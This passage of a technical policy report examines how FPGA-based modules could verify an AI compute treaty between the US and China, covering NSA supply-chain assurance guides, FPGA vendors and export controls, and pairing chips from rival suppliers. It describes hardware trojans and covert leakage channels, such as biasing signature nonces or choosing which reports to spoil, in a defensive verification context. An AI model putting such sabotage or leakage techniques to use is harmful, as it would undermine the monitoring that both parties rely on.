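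The guides don't make clear whether chips with a cryptographic identity need their dies examined. They first call for every test in an industry standard on counterfeits, which includes examining the die. For these chips, they then list only visual inspection and X-rays, which would not reveal a few extra transistors. A treaty should require die examination whether or not a chip has a cryptographic identity.

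For configuration files, level 1 allows some schemes in which the chip and the programme share a secret key. Anyone who extracts that key from one chip can authenticate a false file, and this risk is greater under a treaty because the host has the module. Level 2 removes the risk by requiring public-key signatures. Its evaluation also tests that the mechanism accepts good files and rejects bad ones, though these tests could miss a bypass like JustSTART.

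For design software, a matching hash proves only that the programme received what the vendor released. If the vendor supplies no hash, level 2 allows three alternatives: two cleared people can separately check two separately purchased copies, a second team can repeat the build, or the programme can compare the final bitstream with the gateware.

A matching hash does not help if the vendor's official release is corrupt. The NSA considers it far too expensive for a single programme to certify that the whole toolchain is clean, so from level 2 it requires an equivalence check on the toolchain's output. It acknowledges that secret bitstream formats make this difficult, and points programmes to commercial tools that can read the formats of several chip families. The Pentagon has not fully solved this problem, even though it is a favoured customer of American vendors.

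### What two rivals could copy

The list of threats carries over to a treaty almost unchanged, and so does the practice of layering defences. NSA tells each programme to check for itself that a supplier has dealt with a threat, rather than accept the supplier's statement. Each treaty party would have to do the same.

Level 2 also assumes that one cleared insider is working for the enemy. Clearances and classified buildings are then not enough protection on their own, so the guide often calls for two independent teams with no members in common. The Pentagon has to set up these teams itself, and they still work for the same employer. Under a treaty, the host and the verifier already have separate engineers, who are unlikely to collude.

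Several of the level 2 measures against dishonest inspectors would suit a treaty particularly well. One is to mix chips with known defects into the sample sent to a laboratory. If the laboratory knows that 5 of its 100 chips are defective but invents its reports without looking at the chips, it has a 1 in 75 million chance of naming the right 5. Another is to require the laboratory to return the remains of every chip it takes apart.

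Planted defects can expose a laboratory that overlooks sabotage, but they can't show that a laboratory has invented it. The guide's requirement that programmes send JFAC the coordinates of every window they open on a die may help with this. If two states exchanged coordinates in the same way, a state accused of sabotage could check the claim by opening the same spot on another chip from the same batch. This would settle the dispute if the fab had put the trojan in every chip.

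Another useful measure is to fingerprint each chip. A temporary circuit called a physically unclonable function (PUF) can turn tiny differences in the silicon, which are unique to each chip, into a string of bits. After inspection, the programme loads the circuit into the fabric, records the string and erases the circuit. It can reload the circuit later to check whether someone has swapped the chip. Level 3 requires this for chips that have no cryptographic identity.

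Two states could do the same with a PUF circuit that both had reviewed, so neither would have to rely on a vendor's list of keys. But a host that can read the recorded string could program a substitute chip to repeat it. The level 1 guide recommends keeping the string inside the chip and using it to answer a fresh random number. A PUF also identifies a chip without showing whether it was sabotaged at the fab, so a sabotaged chip would pass every time.

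Simple precautions carry over too, such as numbered seals listed on the shipping documents, and treating a late package as suspect.

### What depends on a friendly vendor and secret tests

At level 1, cleared staff in a cleared building are enough to counter the whole threat of a compromised design cycle. But security clearances have no value between rivals, because for a treaty partner, the other state's cleared engineers are the most likely saboteurs.

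Following the guides also requires a cooperative vendor at nearly every step. The vendor supplies the list of chip identities, the signed software hashes, advice on reproducible builds and, ideally, the chip's layout or a sample known to be good. An American programme can expect this help from an American company, but a Chinese verifier would be asking a company under American law to help it look for American sabotage.

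A laboratory without the vendor's layout can compare the suspect chip with one bought from another distributor, but this works only if the fab has altered some chips and not others. Even having the vendor's layout doesn't help against threat 8 because, according to NSA, no comparison with a reference copy can expose a malicious function that is part of the design.

The level 2 guide's only remedy for threat 8 is to ask JFAC to evaluate the FPGA family, which would be almost no use for a treaty. JFAC shares its findings at various levels of classification. An American general may reasonably accept a secret report from an American laboratory that a chip is safe, but a Chinese official could not check the report and would have to consider that NSA might know of a weakness and prefer not to disclose it. American officials would have the same problem with a secret Chinese report.

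Some of the advice would be wrong for a treaty. JFAC recommends newer chip families because they fix old vulnerabilities and have better security features. Treaty parties may prefer an older chip, despite its known flaws, because it predates the treaty circuit and outsiders have documented its bitstream format.

The guides also cover only manufacture, purchase, programming and the FPGA's first assembly onto a board. Each programme is responsible for protecting the finished system. A missile then goes into a guarded depot, but a treaty module could meet every level 3 requirement on the day it is installed and still have no protection against its host.

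China does not appear to publish rules for military FPGAs comparable to the American guides, which Chinese negotiators can read. It may well have such rules, but outsiders, including American negotiators, cannot tell which threats they cover or how they rank attackers. The two sides could start from the public list of ten threats, but they would have to write the tests together, because neither would accept a standard whose details only the other side could see.

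### Would commercial audits help?

Verification modules for a treaty would probably use commercial chips, so it matters how carefully manufacturers secure them. Kidd and colleagues conclude that most FPGA firms invest too little in giving customers reason to trust them, whether through technical measures, corporate governance or their legal environment. They argue that this happens because firms compete on cost, while much of the damage from an insecure chip falls on other people. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that firms invest too little is thin. They cite an interview with one industry participant and a private round table, and give no figures for security spending.

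They think technical fixes are generally feasible, and that auditing a supplier's organisation is expensive and less effective. They want the US standards agency, NIST, to update its security standards for FPGA products and to write audit standards that help firms look for weaknesses in their own supply chains. Both would extend the military guidance to civilian products.

Better audits would reduce accidental flaws and make sabotage harder for someone acting alone, which benefits both treaty parties. They would protect less against a vendor acting on its government's orders, since the same government could influence the auditor. An audit standard would be much more useful to a treaty if it required the vendor to hand over things that both states can test for themselves, above all the complete bitstream format and the layout of the configuration logic.

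## Who makes FPGAs, and how dependent are the United States and China on each other's?

American companies sell most of the world's FPGAs and all of the largest ones, but they depend on fabs in Taiwan and on packaging plants and raw materials in China. Chinese companies now make FPGAs big enough for some verification jobs, but their largest mass-produced model has less than a tenth of the logic of the largest American one. US export law limits which American chips Chinese buyers can get.

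### The American vendors

Kidd and colleagues put the FPGA market at roughly $10 billion a year, about 1.4% of the chip industry's $697 billion. They took the figure from AMD, whose *From Invention to AI Acceleration* describes a "$10+ billion industry." AMD also claims to have led the market for 25 years in a row, counting Xilinx's years before AMD acquired it.

Precise market shares are hard to find. *FPGA Manufacturers*, by the market-research firm MarketsandMarkets, ranks AMD first and estimates that five American companies (AMD, Altera, Lattice, Microchip and Achronix) together have 80% to 86% of the market. As a rough check, Altera had revenue of $1.6 billion in 2024, according to Tweakers' *Intel wil meerderheidsbelang van Altera verkopen aan investeerder*, and Lattice Semiconductor (2026) reported $523 million for 2025. AMD does not publish its FPGA sales separately, but most of its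 embedded division is the former Xilinx.

| Vendor | Owners | Revenue | Share of a $10 billion market |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Public shareholders | $3.6 billion in 2024 (embedded division) | 36% |
| Altera | Silver Lake 51%, Intel 49% | $1.6 billion in 2024 | 16% |
| Lattice | Public shareholders | $0.5 billion in 2025 | 5% |
| Microchip | Public shareholders | No separate FPGA figure | Unknown |

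These shares add up to 57%. Microchip and Achronix would have to sell another $2.3 billion of FPGAs between them to bring the five companies to 80%. That is very unlikely because Microchip mainly sells microcontrollers and analogue chips. Either the market was well under $10 billion in 2024, a weak year for FPGAs, or the five have a smaller share than MarketsandMarkets estimates.

The ranking is more certain than the percentages, though Lattice is growing quickly. Its FPGA revenue rose about 90% to $252 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *Lattice Semiconductor Stock Surges as AI Data Center Demand Drives Record Revenue*. That is almost half of what the company earned in all of 2025.

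Ownership of FPGA vendors changes often, and it matters to a treaty partner because owners can influence a vendor. Microchip got its FPGA business, including the ProASIC3 line with the hidden test commands, by buying Microsemi. Intel bought Altera for $16.7 billion in 2015 and sold 51% of it to Silver Lake, an American investment firm, in 2025. CNA's *Silver Lake, Intel-backed Altera prepares IPO that could raise over $2 billion* (2026) reports that MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi, invested in the same deal, and that the US government agreed in 2025 to take 9.9% of Intel. Through Intel's remaining 49%, Washington would therefore have an indirect stake of almost 5% in Altera, which is too little to control the company, but a Chinese host would notice it. KSL's *Silver Lake, Intel-backed Altera confidentially files for US IPO* reports that Altera filed confidentially for a stock-market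 listing in September 2026, so its owners may soon change again.

### Fabs, packaging and production lives

According to Kidd and colleagues, most FPGAs on sale are made with 16 to 28 nanometre processes, while the most advanced chips in mid-2025 used 3 nanometres. A single FPGA model often stays in production for 5 to 25 years, because customers can reprogram an old chip for a new task and users such as armed forces want replacements that fit equipment they already have.

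Parties to a treaty could buy the same FPGA model for many years, and inspectors have a better chance of examining older chips. Public tests of using imaging to detect trojans went no smaller than 28 nanometres, so they did not cover the largest modern FPGAs.

*The journey of reprogrammable semiconductors through their supply chain* (Kidd, Lee and Schneier, 2025) describes an industry in which American firms lead in design and software but rely heavily on East Asian fabs, above all TSMC, which makes AMD's Versal chips, for example. The parties have to trust AMD and TSMC separately, because either could sabotage the chip without the other's knowledge. An American verifier may trust AMD and still worry about an infiltrator at TSMC. A Chinese host has no reason to trust either, since AMD is under American law and TSMC is in Taiwan, which depends on American military support.

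Altera's newest chips require trust in two closely linked American companies. The Agilex 2X series is made on two Intel processes, Intel 10nm and Intel 7, according to Mynavi News' *FPGAのロジック容量を最大4倍に、Alteraが次世代「Agilex 2X」の技術詳細を説明* (2026), a Japanese report on a company briefing. Intel also owns 49% of Altera. This leaves an American verifier with one fewer foreign company to suspect, but it makes collusion against a Chinese host easier, because the US government could instruct both firms.

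China has some influence over American chips through the packaging stage. Kidd and colleagues report that American vendors use Chinese firms for assembly, testing and packaging. China also controls about 99% of the market for refined gallium, which they describe as an essential input for making FPGAs. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, and the price rose by 80% over the following months. China suspended the ban in November 2025.

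### The Chinese vendors

China's government began a huge campaign of investment in the country's chip industry in 2014, according to *Reprogramming the future* (Lee, Kidd and Schneier, 2025), which uses FPGAs as its example. Kidd and colleagues say the vendors Anlogic, Gowin and Pango have all received substantial state support and started at the cheap end of the market. The fourth important vendor is Fudan Microelectronics, which grew out of Fudan University in Shanghai.

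**Anlogic** publishes the most about its finances because it is listed in Shanghai and sells little besides FPGAs. Its largest shareholder, with 29.11%, is Huada Semiconductor, part of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation. Anlogic's annual report also lists the national chip investment fund, often called the Big Fund, as a shareholder (Anlogic, 2026). Anlogic says that nobody controls the company.

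Anlogic's prospectus for a new share issue, *2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集说明书（申报稿）* (2026), shows that its revenue fell from 701 million yuan in 2023 to 520 million (about $70 million) in 2025, when it lost 272 million yuan. Anlogic wants to raise up to 1.26 billion yuan and spend 726 million of it to develop very large FPGAs, in single-die and multi-die versions, with FinFET transistors, the type that advanced processes use. It warns that the project is at an early stage and could fail. The project's budget, roughly $100 million over several years, is modest. Lattice, which makes only small and mid-sized FPGAs, spent nearly $190 million on research and development in 2025 alone.

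The prospectus also says that Anlogic had to exchange some of its PHOENIX chips in 2024 and 2025 because a supplier's manufacturing process had deviated. Anlogic wrote down 50 million yuan of inventory, although it says the returned chips passed a second test and do not differ from normal ones. Since this accidental deviation reached customers, a deliberate one designed to pass tests could too.

**Fudan Microelectronics** is a larger company, but it also sells memory and smart-card chips. It earned about 740 million yuan from FPGAs and other products in the first half of 2026, according to *交付周期从8至12周拉长至约52周* (蔡, 2026), an article in China's National Business Daily. Most of its FPGAs use a 28-nanometre process. TMTPost's *国产FPGA，机会来了*, a Chinese trade article from August 2026, says that Fudan has also developed FinFET models and that its FPGAs range from 50,000 to 4 million logic cells. A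 logic cell, the unit vendors use to advertise capacity, is roughly one small LUT with a flip-flop.

According to Kidd and colleagues, **Pango** is the largest FPGA supplier to Huawei, China's biggest maker of telecoms equipment. Its Titan-3 family has up to 1.3 million logic cells. TMTPost calls it the most advanced Chinese FPGA in mass production, which suggests that Fudan is not yet shipping its 4-million-cell chip in volume. Pango is also developing a bigger family, Visto-3.

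**Gowin** makes smaller chips and is marketing its new GW3A family, which has about 6,000 to 90,000 LUTs, in Europe, the United States and Japan (GOWIN Semiconductor, 2026). An older family goes up to about 138,000 LUTs.

Each company has its own toolchain, such as Anlogic's TangDynasty and Pango's Pango Design Suite. An American verifying a Chinese chip would therefore depend on the vendor's software as much as a Chinese verifier of an AMD chip does. Gowin is a partial exception because volunteers have documented some of its formats.

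| Vendor | Large FPGA | Logic cells | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | VP1902 | 18.5 million | TSMC, 7 nm |
| Altera | Agilex 27, announced in October 2026 | About 16 million (estimate) | Intel 7 |
| Fudan | FinFET series | Up to 4 million | Between 10 and 20 nm |
| Pango | Titan-3 | 1.3 million | FinFET |

The Altera figure is the Mynavi reporter's estimate, based on Altera's claim that the new chip has up to four times the logic of a high-end Agilex 9 model. Vendors also count logic cells differently, so only the large gaps in the table are meaningful.

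Larger FPGAs are harder to inspect because they often combine several dies. Each extra die needs its own examination, and a stacked die blocks the view of the one beneath it. The VP1902 joins four dies in one package, and Fudan and Anlogic also plan to combine dies. Altera would not tell Mynavi News whether the Agilex 27 stacks several logic dies. Treaty designers therefore have a good reason to choose a smaller chip if it is sufficient.

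### Which verification jobs could a Chinese FPGA do?

The worst-case traffic gateway needs about 66,000 six-input LUTs for hashing. AMD counts each such LUT on the Virtex-7 as 1.6 logic cells, so hashing takes about 106,000 cells, or 8% of the largest Titan-3 from the Chinese company Pango. Even if the Titan-3 ran each hashing circuit at half the speed and so needed twice as many, the circuits would fill only about a sixth of the chip.

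Network connections are a tighter limit than logic. Fudan's transceivers run at up to 32 gigabits per second, according to TMTPost. Those on AMD's and Altera's high-end chips reach 112, and Altera advertises up to 256 for the Agilex 27. Ignoring overheads, the number of transceivers needed to receive the traffic is as follows.

| Job | Traffic | At 32 Gb/s each | At 112 Gb/s each | At 256 Gb/s each |
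|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing at the gateway | 320 Gb/s | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Tap between servers | 800 Gb/s | 25 | 8 | 4 |

Ten transceivers is an ordinary number for a large FPGA. The tap is harder to build because of both the number of transceivers it needs and the speed at which they must run. Many of the newest data-centre links send about 100 gigabits per second down each lane, which a 32-gigabit transceiver cannot read. The designers would have to put a converter chip in front of the FPGA, and both sides would have to trust that chip too.

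Chips from any of the four vendors can handle the smaller jobs. Counting operations, comparing two hashes, or checking a bitstream in a loader before it enters the main FPGA needs only a few thousand LUTs and no fast links. A Gowin chip could do these, and it could probably also hash the traffic on a slower network link, since one SHA-3 circuit needs about 5,500 LUTs.

China could therefore supply its own FPGAs for a gateway that checks traffic at the edge of a data centre, which matters for any scheme that combines both countries' chips. It would still depend on AMD or Altera for taps inside the cluster. The two companies together have over 90% of the high-end market, according to TMTPost.

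### The shortage of 2026

TMTPost reports that AMD and Lattice told customers in early 2026 that prices would rise by 10% to 20% from March. The report's details are unreliable, because it lists Stratix, Arria and Agilex as AMD products when they are Altera's. Lattice's 10% increase covered the ECP5, one of the few FPGA families with good open-source tools.

Delivery times are the more serious problem. Cai Ding (蔡) of the National Business Daily writes that the wait for imported FPGAs grew from the usual 8 to 12 weeks to about 52. TMTPost gives the same figure and quotes a distributor as saying that, for chips in stock, the price of one imported model rose from 220 to 850 yuan during the year and another from 120 to 1,200. TMTPost describes this as a rise of 7 to 10 times, but the first price rose by a factor of about 3.9.

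Lattice's results confirm the strong demand but not the 52-week wait. In the third quarter of 2026, the company reported a growing backlog of orders, and its inventory fell from 153 days' worth to 116. AMD and Altera do not appear to have confirmed the wait publicly either. The two Chinese articles may overstate the problem, since they present it as an opportunity for domestic vendors, and one relies partly on an Anlogic manager. Anlogic has benefited, since 蔡 reports that it expected revenue of 410 to 450 million yuan for the first half of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier.

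According to both articles, the main cause is AI. Each data-centre server uses several small FPGAs to manage boards and connections, and TMTPost says the big vendors have moved production towards more profitable AI products. The parties to an AI treaty would probably have to buy their FPGAs during the AI boom.

Shortages also make purchases less secure. Buyers who cannot wait a year turn to independent traders, and a chip that sells for ten times its normal price attracts counterfeiters. Inspectors who wanted to pick chips at random from many distributors would find little stock.

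### Export licences and the Entity List

The US Commerce Department requires a licence for exports of the most capable FPGAs to China. Its control list covers any FPGA with more than 700 single-ended digital inputs and outputs, or with transceivers that can together carry 500 gigabits per second or more in one direction. Rules on AI accelerators, which Washington introduced in 2022 and tightened in 2023, can also apply to FPGAs with enough arithmetic power.

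An American chip below the 500-gigabit limit could do one of the two main jobs, hashing 320 gigabits per second in a gateway, but not the other, receiving 800 gigabits per second in a tap. The limit applies to the chip's total transceiver capacity, so a chip with twenty 28-gigabit transceivers exceeds it at 560, even if the module connects only twelve of them.

The United States also restricts who may make large chips for Chinese designers. Under a rule of January 2025, fabs outside China must presume that a logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI processor. One way to rebut that presumption is to have an approved packaging firm confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, a limit that rises in later years. Altera's Stratix 10 GX 10M, an FPGA with 10.2 million logic elements, has 43.3 billion transistors. A Chinese vendor that wanted to make an FPGA that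 large would probably need a Chinese fab.

The United States also restricts exports through its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive goods covered by US export rules without a licence. The government added Huawei in 2019, SMIC (China's largest chip manufacturer) in 2020, and Fudan Microelectronics in September 2025. The list doesn't restrict purchases from these companies, so an American verifier could still buy a Fudan chip. But American engineers might need a licence to help Fudan adapt the chip, unless they used only published information. From December 2027, a separate law will bar US federal agencies from buying electronics that contain SMIC's chips. If SMIC made a Chinese vendor's FPGAs, an agency would need a waiver to buy a module containing them.

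The United States can also put pressure on China through design software, because Chinese chip designers widely use programs from the American companies Cadence and Synopsys. In May 2025, the US government told both companies to stop selling to China without a licence, then withdrew the order about six weeks later as part of a trade deal.

### What China asked of AMD

China has used its competition law to secure its supply of FPGAs. AMD needed approval from China's competition regulator to buy Xilinx because both companies had large sales there. The regulator approved the purchase in January 2022, on conditions that last at least six years. AMD must keep supplying Xilinx FPGAs to Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. It may not force customers to buy its processors and FPGAs together, and it must keep the FPGAs compatible with other companies' processors.

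These conditions protect Chinese buyers from AMD's own decisions, but AMD still cannot deliver a chip that US law forbids it to export. They show that a state can demand supply commitments from a foreign vendor when it has something the vendor wants. The US government used a similar power over ownership in 2017, when President Trump blocked the sale of Lattice to an investment firm with Chinese state backing.

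### What concentration does to a treaty

For the largest FPGAs, the parties to a treaty could choose between two vendors, whose chips are made at two fabs. This makes some of the monitoring easier. Inspectors could follow every design revision of one or two chip models and image them in depth, and negotiators would need only one or two companies to disclose their bitstream formats.

But a government that wants to plant a trojan also has only one or two companies to approach. A flaw like JustSTART, which was present in two of the market leader's FPGA families, could affect most modules in both countries at once.

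A vendor can also refuse to sell FPGAs, or a government can forbid the sale. Kidd and colleagues distinguish between the risk that suppliers "can't make" enough FPGAs, for example after an earthquake in Taiwan, and the risk that they "won't sell" them. They consider the second more likely. They also think China would be tempted to restrict FPGA exports, because the market is so small that China would lose little money while the United States would lose chips that its armed forces need. The same reasoning applies to US restrictions on exports to China.

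A treaty would account for a small share of FPGA sales. If it required 10,000 modules, each with a $4,000 FPGA, the order would be worth $40 million, or 0.4% of the estimated $10 billion in annual sales. In a shortage, vendors would have no strong commercial reason to fill that order before those of larger customers. The US government could use the Defense Production Act to make American vendors prioritize it, but China has no such power over them.

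The danger continues after the first delivery because failed modules must be replaced. If 5% of 10,000 modules fail each year, the parties need 500 replacements a year, or 7,500 over 15 years. A state that wanted to escape monitoring could delay export licences and let the modules fail one by one, without openly breaking the agreement.

Kidd and colleagues recommend that the United States build a national stockpile of important FPGAs. A purely American stockpile would not convince China in a treaty, because China could not know what had happened to the chips in storage. A joint stockpile bought before the treaty would avoid this problem. The two governments could also write the export licences into the agreement and treat a late delivery like a refusal to sign an urgent update, giving inspectors more access until the chips arrive.

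## Does pairing an American and a Chinese FPGA solve the problem?

Each module could contain both an American and a Chinese FPGA, which would avoid having to choose between them. Both FPGAs would run the same treaty logic on the same traffic, and a report would count only if their results matched. Each state could then trust a report because its own chip had produced the same result. But either chip could stop the module from working, and the host would have one more chip that might leak its secrets.

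*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists a similar defence against back doors. Several Guarantee Processors from different manufacturers would run the same instructions, and the device would compare their outputs. Safety engineers use a similar method, called lockstep, to tolerate faults. With three processors, the device could take a vote. Petrie and Aarne call this "¾ voting", although three voters usually need two to agree. They warn that extra processors may make it easier for a single compromised one to sabotage the use of the host's AI chips.

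FPGAs make it easier to use several suppliers. In *SAFER PATH*, an earlier Australian defence project, Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby combined processors that had to behave identically but come from independent sources. They later acknowledged that such variants are hard to buy off the shelf. Two FPGA vendors already sell blank chips that can run the same gateware, except for the parts that use hard blocks.

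### What each side gains and loses

Suppose the host is American and the verifier is Chinese. The host can send a false report of compliance only if both chips produce the same false result, so it would have to corrupt the Chinese chip. The verifier would likewise have to corrupt the American chip to accuse the host falsely.

| | Host's chip alone | Verifier's chip alone | Both must match |
|---|---|---|---|
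| False report of compliance | Host can arrange it | Host must corrupt the verifier's chip | Host must corrupt the verifier's chip |
| False report of a violation | Verifier must corrupt the host's chip | Verifier can arrange it | Verifier must corrupt the host's chip |
| Module stops working | Host can arrange it | Verifier can arrange it | Either can arrange it |
| Host's secrets leak | Verifier must corrupt the host's chip | Verifier can arrange it | Verifier can arrange it |

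The pair gives each side the better of the two single-chip options for getting true reports, but the host would have better availability and secrecy with its own chip alone.

A pair is much safer in a module that only reports than in one that controls whether AI chips may run, as a full FlexHEG would. If the module has that control, either state could prepare a signal that makes its own FPGAs disagree with their partners, which would shut down its rival's data centres.

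A mismatch also starts a dispute over which chip gave the false hash, and the host's stored data can't settle it. If the host is American and the American chip gave the false hash, the host can produce false data to match. If the Chinese chip gave it, the host's true data will match the American chip's hash. The Chinese verifier sees the same result in both cases, so inspectors would have to examine the module or install a fresh pair and see whether the mismatch returns.

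### Chance faults and hostile states

Pairing looks very effective if faults occur by chance. Suppose each chip independently has a 10% chance of being bad, and bad chips always give the same false result. Both chips in a pair are bad with probability $0.1^2=1\%$, and at least one is bad with probability $1-0.9^2=19\%$.

| Rule | False report possible | Module can be blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 10% | 10% |
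| Two chips must match | 1% | 19% |
| Two of three must match | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three chips must match | 0.1% | 27.1% |

These figures make two of three look like the best compromise, but they understate the risk in a treaty, where each side already knows which chip to suspect. A Chinese verifier should assume that the American host controls the American chip, and so put the chance that this chip is bad at 100% rather than 10%. A false report then requires only that the verifier's own chip also be bad, so the risk is 10% rather than 1%.

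A pair protects each state exactly as well as its own chip would alone, but it lets one module protect both states at once. Each state still needs to secure its own chip, because if the host has corrupted the verifier's chip, the other chip does not protect the verifier. Either state can also block the module at any time, regardless of the failure rate.

Adding a third chip makes things worse for rivals. Under a two-of-three rule, the host already controls one vote and needs only one more. If each of the other two chips independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the verifier's risk of a false report rises from 10% with two chips to 19% with three. Whoever controls the third chip also decides every dispute between the other two. A neutral third chip might be hard to find, because American companies make all the largest FPGAs.

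Spare chips can protect against accidental failures without giving anyone a deciding vote. The module could hold two FPGAs from each country and require a match between at least one American and one Chinese chip. If each chip has an independent 5% chance of failing, the module's chance of failure drops from 9.75% with one pair to about 0.5% with two. Spares don't protect against sabotage, because a state that can block one of its chips can block both.

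### Routing the output through the host's chip

Both FPGAs receive the host's traffic, so the verifier's chip could leak it. The host could allow that chip only one outside connection, a short link to the host's own chip. The host's chip would compute the same report, compare the two bit by bit, and forward the verifier's signed copy only if they matched. This would prevent a leak, whereas the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose only lets the host detect one afterward.

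This blocks the obvious way to leak data but leaves smaller channels open. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so the same report has many valid signatures. A compromised chip can keep trying random numbers until the last ten bits of the signature match ten bits of a secret, which takes about 1,000 attempts. It could leak a 256-bit key in 26 valid signatures. Using a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message prevents this.

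The verifier's chip could also leak information by choosing which reports to spoil. If the module sends one report an hour, or 720 a month, and the host replaces it when more than three in a month fail to match, there are about 62 million ways to choose up to three reports to spoil. The pattern can therefore carry about 26 bits a month. Leaking a 256-bit key would take about ten months, so the host could change its keys more often than that. To counter a related channel, in which the chip fakes hardware failures, Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding random false failures that outsiders could not tell from real ones.

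The host would still have to filter the module's power supply and shield its radio emissions, since the comparison covers only the data link.

Under this arrangement, the verifier's chip cannot raise an alarm on its own. If it detects a violation and the host's chip reports compliance, the two results do not match and no report is sent. The verifier notices only that a report is missing, so the treaty would need a fixed schedule of reports and would have to treat a missing one as a possible violation. Ordinary breakdowns would also stop reports, adding to the inspectors' work. If 5% of 10,000 modules fail each year, inspectors will have about ten breakdowns to investigate every week, and a cheating host could hope that its missing report would be mistaken for one of them.

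Another idea is to prevent any chip from seeing all the data. In a later version of their design, described in *Hardware Trojan Resistant Computation using Heterogeneous COTS Processors* (2013), Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby had four groups of three processors take turns calculating prime numbers, so each processor saw only about a quarter of the results. This limits what one bad chip can leak. It helps much less against a state that has supplied a chip to every group, because the state could combine what its chips leak.

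*Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography* (Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues) mentions a stronger countermeasure, multiparty computation, in which several chips jointly compute a result from pieces of data that individually reveal nothing. It requires more complicated circuits and usually many messages between the chips. That may be acceptable for an occasional signature, but it would be very hard for hundreds of gigabits of traffic per second.

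### Who compares the results?

If a third chip compares the two results, both states have to trust it, because a trojan could make it always report a match.

A comparator can at least be much smaller than the circuits it checks. The voting logic that Beaumont and colleagues built for three processors took 125 LUTs, compared with 2,516 for one of the processors. They argue that a small circuit made of simple, repeated parts is far cheaper to certify than a whole processor. But their design still requires the voting logic to be free of trojans, and they put that logic in the same FPGA as the rest of the design.

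For reports, the states can avoid a shared comparator. Each FPGA signs its result with its own key, and the verifier checks on its own computer that both chips have validly signed identical contents before accepting a report. Even if the host's chip compares the results first to prevent leaks, it cannot turn a mismatch into an acceptable report because it cannot forge the other chip's signature.

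A module that switches AI chips on and off needs a comparator on site. One option is to put two simple switches in series, with each FPGA controlling one, so that power flows only when both are closed. Inspectors from both states could examine these switches much more easily than an FPGA.

Wu and colleagues describe another way to avoid needing a central judge. Each chip in their system attaches check bits to its output, and the next chip uses them to verify the data. Like their parity checks, this works only if an attacker cannot determine the bits. Two FPGAs that hash the same traffic have an advantage here because each can recompute the other's hash from its own copy of the data.

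The verifier's chip has to receive its own copy of the traffic independently of the host's chip, or it may correctly hash data that the host has already altered. A passive splitter on the fibre should feed each FPGA directly, and each FPGA needs its own transceivers, clock and power supply. This works for hashing, which only reads packets, but two chips cannot both rewrite the same packet. When the gateway overwrites header fields, one chip has to make the change and another has to check the result.

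### Making two different chips match

A hash function gives the same answer on any chip that computes it correctly. Getting two chips to match beyond that takes careful design, as two experiments with processors built from FPGA logic show.

Li and Skadron (2015), in *TMR*, put three copies of the same processor on one Xilinx FPGA, with a shared clock and shared inputs. In theory the copies should have matched at every tick, but they drifted apart, apparently because they checked for incoming network data at different moments. After Li and Skadron added points in the program where each processor waits for the others, the system ran for tens of hours without errors. They also gave the copies different memory caches to imitate different designs.

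To test the defence, researchers planted a trojan in one copy's network controller. When a packet contained the word "attack", the controller replaced all incoming data with garbage. The other two copies outvoted the compromised one, and the system identified it as faulty. Triplication took 2.7 to 2.9 times the area and lowered the maximum clock speed from 110 to 100 megahertz.

Beaumont and colleagues combined three different processor designs on one FPGA. Each processor ran its own compiled version of the program, and the voting logic made it wait at every access to shared memory until the other two had made the same request. The vote had to be unanimous, so the system halted if any processor was reset or made a request out of order. The combined system took 1,436 seconds to find the primes below 5,000, compared with 732 for the slowest processor alone.

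Both teams used a single FPGA, so a trojan in its configuration logic could have affected every copy. Li and Skadron proposed using processors from different vendors as the next step. Researchers have kept working on synchronising different designs, as in Georgia Tech's *Heterogeneous Lock-Step Processors*, a project for safety-critical uses such as cars. But nobody appears to have published a security test that pairs FPGAs from an American and a Chinese vendor.

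A hashing module should lose much less speed than these processors did, because its chips need to compare only finished hashes. If each hash covers 150 packets of 200 bytes, 320 gigabits per second of traffic produces only about 340 megabits per second of hashes.

But the chips must group the packets identically. If one misses a packet and still counts to 150, every later group starts in a different place and no later hashes match. The groups therefore need boundaries that both chips can detect after an error. Timestamps cause a similar problem, because two clocks never match exactly. Cankaya and colleagues avoid it by having the host and the verifier each timestamp the hashes as they arrive.

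Transmission errors will still cause some mismatches. If each chip misreads one bit in a trillion, then at 320 gigabits per second the pair produces a mismatch about every 1.6 seconds. A host could hide undeclared messages among these errors. Each mismatched group holds 30 kilobytes, so if the verifier ignored mismatches at this rate, the host could send out about 1.7 gigabytes a day, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under two years. Better error correction would make mismatches rarer, and the verifier could concentrate its challenges on the remaining mismatched groups.

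Random sampling is even harder to do with paired chips. Both chips have to keep the same packets, so the host's chip must be told which packets the module has selected, and a host that can read this from its own chip could evade the sampling. It is safer to hash every packet and choose the sample later.

### Splitting a key among untrusted chips

Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (*A Touch of Evil*, 2017) built Myst, a device that protects secret keys by combining chips from different suppliers. It has 120 smart-card chips on a custom board, in 40 groups of three. The three chips in a group come from different manufacturers, and each holds a share of a key that never exists in one place. An FPGA passes messages between the chips, but it is treated as untrusted, so the chips sign their messages to let the others detect if the FPGA alters one.

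The joint key is the sum of the two chips' shares, and neither chip ever obtains it. Suppose chip A holds 5 and chip B holds 9, so the joint key is 14. To sign a message, each chip needs a fresh random number, say 40 for A and 31 for B. A hash turns the message into a number, say 3. Chip A returns $40-5\times3=25$ and chip B returns $31-9\times3=4$. The sum, 29, is what a single chip with the key 14 and the random number 71 would have produced, because $71-14\times3=29$.

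To create the joint key, each chip generates a secret share and a corresponding public value, and the joint public key is the sum of the public values. If chip B received chip A's public value before sending its own, it could subtract A's value from its contribution, and B alone would then hold the secret for the joint key. To prevent this, Myst has each chip send a hash of its public value before any chip reveals the value itself.

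Mavroudis and colleagues measured 315 decryptions and 77 signatures per second with all 40 groups working. Signing and decrypting took less than 1% longer with several chips than with one, and creating a key took about 0.3 seconds longer with three. One signature took about half a second, so a single group can sign about two reports a second, which is enough for a treaty module if each report contains a long list of hashes.

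If each of $k$ chips has an independent probability $p$ of being bad, the chance that at least one is sound is

$$1-p^k$$

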